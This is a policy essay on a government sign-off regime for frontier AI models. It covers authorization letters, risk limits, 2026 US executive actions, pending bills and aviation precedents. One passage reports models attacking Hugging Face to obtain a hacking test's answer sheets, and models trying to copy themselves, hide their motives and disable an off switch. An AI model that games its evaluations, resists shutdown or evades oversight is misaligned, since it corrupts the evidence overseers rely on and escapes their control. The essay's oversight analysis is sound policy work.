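> The Commissioner authorizes the company to offer Model 7 through its own servers for six months from today. The Commissioner accepts the risk that criminals will sometimes get past the cyber filter, as outside testers did in 3 of 40 attempts. The company will run the filter on all traffic, including its contractors' traffic. It will offer the version that can operate a computer to no more than 500 vetted customers until the testers have repeated their attack. This authorization does not cover publishing the model's weights. It ends immediately if anyone publishes a reliable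 way around the filter, if the company stops keeping logs, or if the model reaches a system outside its test environment.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers already write much of the other documentation an authorization would require for their own use, but their own executives sign it.

### The case for a signature

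Hospitals and federal agencies run systems that they know can fail, and nobody asks them to prove otherwise. An official authorizing an AI model would likewise decide whether its known weaknesses are tolerable under the stated conditions. People who demand proof that a model is safe, and developers who reply that such proof is impossible, are both arguing about a standard that authorization wouldn't require and that systems already in use, such as MRI scanners, don't meet.

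The letter would also create a record that others could check. If an official had authorized Anthropic's models on condition that the biological filters ran on all traffic, the unfiltered contractor platforms would have breached that condition, and somebody would have had to answer for the breach.

The conditions of an authorization can change as evidence comes in. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and the government cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A short trial like this delays the broad launch, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad the worst case is.

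Suppose a model brings its users $40 million a month in benefits but may have a flaw that would let criminals steal $100 million in the first month, before the developer fixes it. Limiting the model to 2% of customers for that month gives up $39.2 million in benefits and, if the flaw exists, prevents $98 million in theft. The limit is worth it only if the chance of a flaw is above 40%. If the danger is instead a $50 billion disaster, and the limit cuts its probability by 98%, the same delay is justified once the chance of disaster without the limit exceeds 0.08%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the regime should cover only models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, because for ordinary fraud it would often cost more than it saved.

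### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Most of the people frontier AI puts at risk, whether of fraud or an epidemic, never agreed to that risk, and nobody can opt out of a world where criminals have better hacking tools. Authorizing officials already accept risks for people who have no say, and the usual justification is that these officials answer to an elected government. That justification works reasonably well for Americans, but not for people in other countries, such as patients at a hospital in Nairobi. A fund paid for by developers could compensate victims of ordinary misuse anywhere, but it would run out after a catastrophe that cost more than the developers were worth.

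The objection that some harm is irreversible applies mainly to catastrophes. Security practice depends on recovery. A retailer restores its database from a backup, and an agency reissues a stolen grant. Some ordinary misuse is irreversible too, such as an intimate image that spreads online, but society can change the rules before the next case, which it might not be able to do after a large enough catastrophe. Congress could respond by listing a few risks that no official may accept, such as a plausible path to mass deaths, so that the developer has to close the path instead of debating its probability. The list should be short because refusing a model can also do permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cancer drug that the model would have sped up.

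Published weights are a problem for both kinds of risk. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An official could no longer add a condition or withdraw the authorization, and users could remove the safeguards. Publishing weights therefore needs a separate decision, based on tests with the safeguards removed. The decision would have no end date, because no one could enforce it.

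The government might also struggle to enforce that decision. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) calls for free-speech protections in any licensing system either way in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI wouldn't need US approval to publish weights in China. A US regime could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it. A few months' delay would still be useful if hospitals and banks used it to fix their systems.

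Unlike a payroll database, an AI model can also interfere with the evidence about itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for a test of their hacking ability. A score obtained that way would be weak evidence of the skills the test was meant to measure. The article also reports that people have caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch.

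This objection is most serious for loss of control, since whether a customer can get past a filter depends much less on the model's cooperation. The official should give most weight to evidence the model can't alter, such as logs on a separate system and proof that the test network has no outside connection. But if a more capable model leaves the official with less evidence they can trust, that is a reason to refuse authorization.

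An ATO covers one system with a known purpose, while a frontier model has millions of uses. Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software used with it, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse it. No official could review every use, which is a problem for managing both ordinary misuse and catastrophic risk. But an official could review a short list of powers, such as answering questions, operating a computer, spending money and controlling laboratory equipment. Each would need its own tests and conditions.

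Lastly, the signer may be unable to refuse. A chief executive who refuses loses sales to a competitor. A government official may face pressure from agencies that already use the developer's previous model and from a White House worried about China. FedRAMP approved GCC High under less pressure. Requiring the decision before anyone depends on the model would help, but some pressure would remain whatever the risk. If an official can't refuse, a signature is worse than none because it gives a dangerous model the government's approval.

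### What the US government did in 2026

Between June and August 2026, the US government assembled several parts of an authorization regime without a new law. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

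Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the basis for a workable regime but should have been mandatory. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Besides being voluntary, it doesn't require anyone to accept or refuse the risk when the 30 days are over. Its threshold is also based only on cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

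Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order made both models unavailable to the public until July 1. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter and finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

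Others doubt the legal basis for the government's action. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, to control who may use a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Commerce Department itself has said that potential access to controlled information is not a "release" of it. An article in Just Security argues that a general system of compulsory approval would be even harder to defend without a statute.

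The reasons for the action are also in dispute. Another article in Just Security says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk in February. Some observers suspect retaliation. Without a published threshold or test result, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted for safety reasons or to retaliate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

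Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program had become an involuntary approval system. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the wider pattern as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

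Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that this is licensing in practice. He argues that no single step created a license, but that after the action against Anthropic, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. His inference is reasonable, though it rests on the timing and on what OpenAI would have guessed. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access to some of the models it tests.

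These events are good evidence that a government can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers, even after release. OPM's director never managed to stop 11 of the agency's own systems. But an authorization regime needs both documentation and refusals. The federal process for computer systems has produced a great many documents but few refusals, and the government's refusal in Anthropic's case left hardly any public record.

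### The rule for the government's own AI

The government already has something like a sign-off for AI that its agencies use. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, calls AI *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment, and have someone who didn't work on the system review the assessment. The assessment must also record that someone accepted the risk, apparently with that person's signature. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would seriously obstruct critical work, and the same pressure to avoid disruption kept OPM's systems running.

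This signature covers a particular use of AI rather than the model itself. If the grants agency uses a chatbot to screen applications, its official accepts the risk that the chatbot wrongly rejects a family, but not the risk that the same model helps a stranger attack a power station. The memorandum is a useful precedent for the form of a sign-off, but no one in government signs off on most of the risk from a frontier model.

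### Bills that would create a sign-off

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act comes closest to an authorization regime because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

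Other proposals differ on who decides. Senate bill S. 2938 would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without complying with an Energy Department evaluation program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it (summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, summarizing a Reuters report). The same week, Senators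 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

The biggest practical difference is what happens if no official does anything:

| Bill | Who can stop a model | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model stays unreleased |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department runs the evaluations | The developer still has to comply before deployment |
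| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The model stays in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The model stays in use |

An ATO works like the first row. Without a signature, the grants website doesn't open.

#### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, shows in detail how a sign-off might work. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. The verifier's lead partner would sign each report to certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would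 have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether they were adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. These rules would have answered most of the complaints about the action against Anthropic.

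However, nobody in this version accepts the residual risk. If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent, the verifier recommends repairs and the model stays in use. The fines in the verification section apply to a developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or report properly, but not to one that runs a model its verifier considers too dangerous.

The bill's standard for acceptable mitigation is also weaker than it sounds, because a model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $20 billion a year. If one brings $10 billion a year in benefits and the other brings $200 billion, only the second passes, although both pose the same danger to the public. The result also doesn't depend on whether the people who benefit are the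 people at risk.

### How aviation sets the limit

Aviation regulators set the tolerable risk before they see an aircraft, and they don't loosen the limit for a more profitable one. Under US rules for large airliners, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means once in a billion flight-hours. No single failure may have that effect, however unlikely it is.

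Aviation regulators used the accident record to set their limit of one per billion flight-hours for each possible catastrophic failure. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours. Although they chose the 100 arbitrarily, they started from a measured accident rate. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a regulator who copied aviation's number would have no data to support it.

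The single-failure rule is easier to apply to frontier AI, because it doesn't depend on a probability. Anthropic's biological filters failed it, because one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. An official could check whether a single wrong setting, stolen password or dishonest employee would open any path to catastrophe. If so, the developer would have to add a second, independent barrier before the official could sign.

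Aviation also shows how a strong regulator can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the safety limit that Boeing's 737 MAX had to meet, but left much of the review to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The FAA certified the plane, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and after the second the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. An official authorizing AI models would depend on developers at least as much, and would need the same power to suspend a model's use.

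### Who should sign?

| | Company executive | Government official | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Depends on the testers | Good, if it has full access |
| Main pressure | Sales and competitors | Politics, and blame for delay or disaster | Fees and continued access |
| Answers to | Board and shareholders | Elected government and courts | Whoever funds or licenses it |
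| Power to stop a release | Yes | Yes, if Congress grants it | Only if the law grants it |

The company's executives should sign, because they know the most about the model and can fix its problems. For ordinary misuse, their signature may be enough. Fraud and harassment happen often enough for outsiders to measure them, and courts can make a large developer pay for much of the damage. For catastrophic risks, the company would be accepting a risk of harm to the public that it could never compensate.

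An independent body would judge the evidence better. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, so more firms will soon be doing this work. But a testing firm has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should tolerate. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but with this much, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

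That leaves a government official to accept the catastrophic risk. NIST already reserves such decisions for government personnel, and no company or testing firm answers to the public in the same way. The danger is that the government could abuse this power. An administration that controls when a company can earn revenue has a lot of leverage over it, and the James Madison Institute fears that officials would demand concessions, including on what a model may output. The Center for American Progress imagines only one political party getting early access before an election. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that licensing can protect established companies from new competitors, who may not be able to afford the paperwork.

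These arguments are strong against a secret system with unlimited discretion, but weaker against an official who has to apply published limits, give reasons and defend them in court. Limiting the regime to models that could cause a catastrophe would also exempt most small companies.

The three signatures can work together. An executive would attest that the description of the model and its safeguards is true, an independent tester would sign the test results, and the official would then accept or refuse the remaining risk. This is the old division between certifier and accreditor, with the developer's statement added so that somebody is responsible if the facts are wrong.

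### Minimum conditions

The model has to stay off until the official signs, whether it is meant for release or for internal use above the threshold. An official who could stop models only in an emergency would act after people had come to depend on them. If the official misses a deadline, the law could automatically allow a small trial but not a full release. A slow review would then hurt the developer less, and the public would still be protected.

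Someone other than the developer has to publish the risk limits before the tests begin. These should include the single-failure rule and the short list of risks that nobody may accept. If an honest estimate of the risk ranges from well below the limit to well above it, the official should refuse authorization or grant a narrower one.

Testers need a legal right of access that the developer can't withdraw, and it has to cover contractor platforms, internal models and logs as well as the product on sale. The official should choose the testers, and a fee on all large developers should fund their work. LawAI, a legal research group, also calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into developers' internal use of their models. Without these, the official would learn about most failures only when a company chose to disclose them.

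The conditions must be specific enough for an outsider to check, and breaking one must have an automatic consequence. An example is "Run the filter on all traffic, or return to 500 customers the same day." A tester can verify that the filter is running, and the company will want to avoid losing customers. "Maintain appropriate safeguards" is too vague to check and sets no consequence. The developer should also have to demonstrate in a drill that it can shut the model down. No developer can shut down a model once its weights are published, which is another reason to decide on publishing weights separately.

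The official has to publish the decision and its reasons, with secret details available to a court and an inspector general. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases belong to a tradition in which regulators set goals and operators argue how their system meets them. That flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it leaves the official with a lot of discretion. Written reasons let a court see whether the official treated two similar models differently, and let the next official see which assumptions are no longer true.

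Finally, the official needs to be able to refuse authorization without losing the job. A fixed term would help, as would a budget that doesn't depend on how many models pass. If Congress won't provide that protection, it would do better to leave the sign-off with the company, because nobody will mistake a company's signature for the public's consent.
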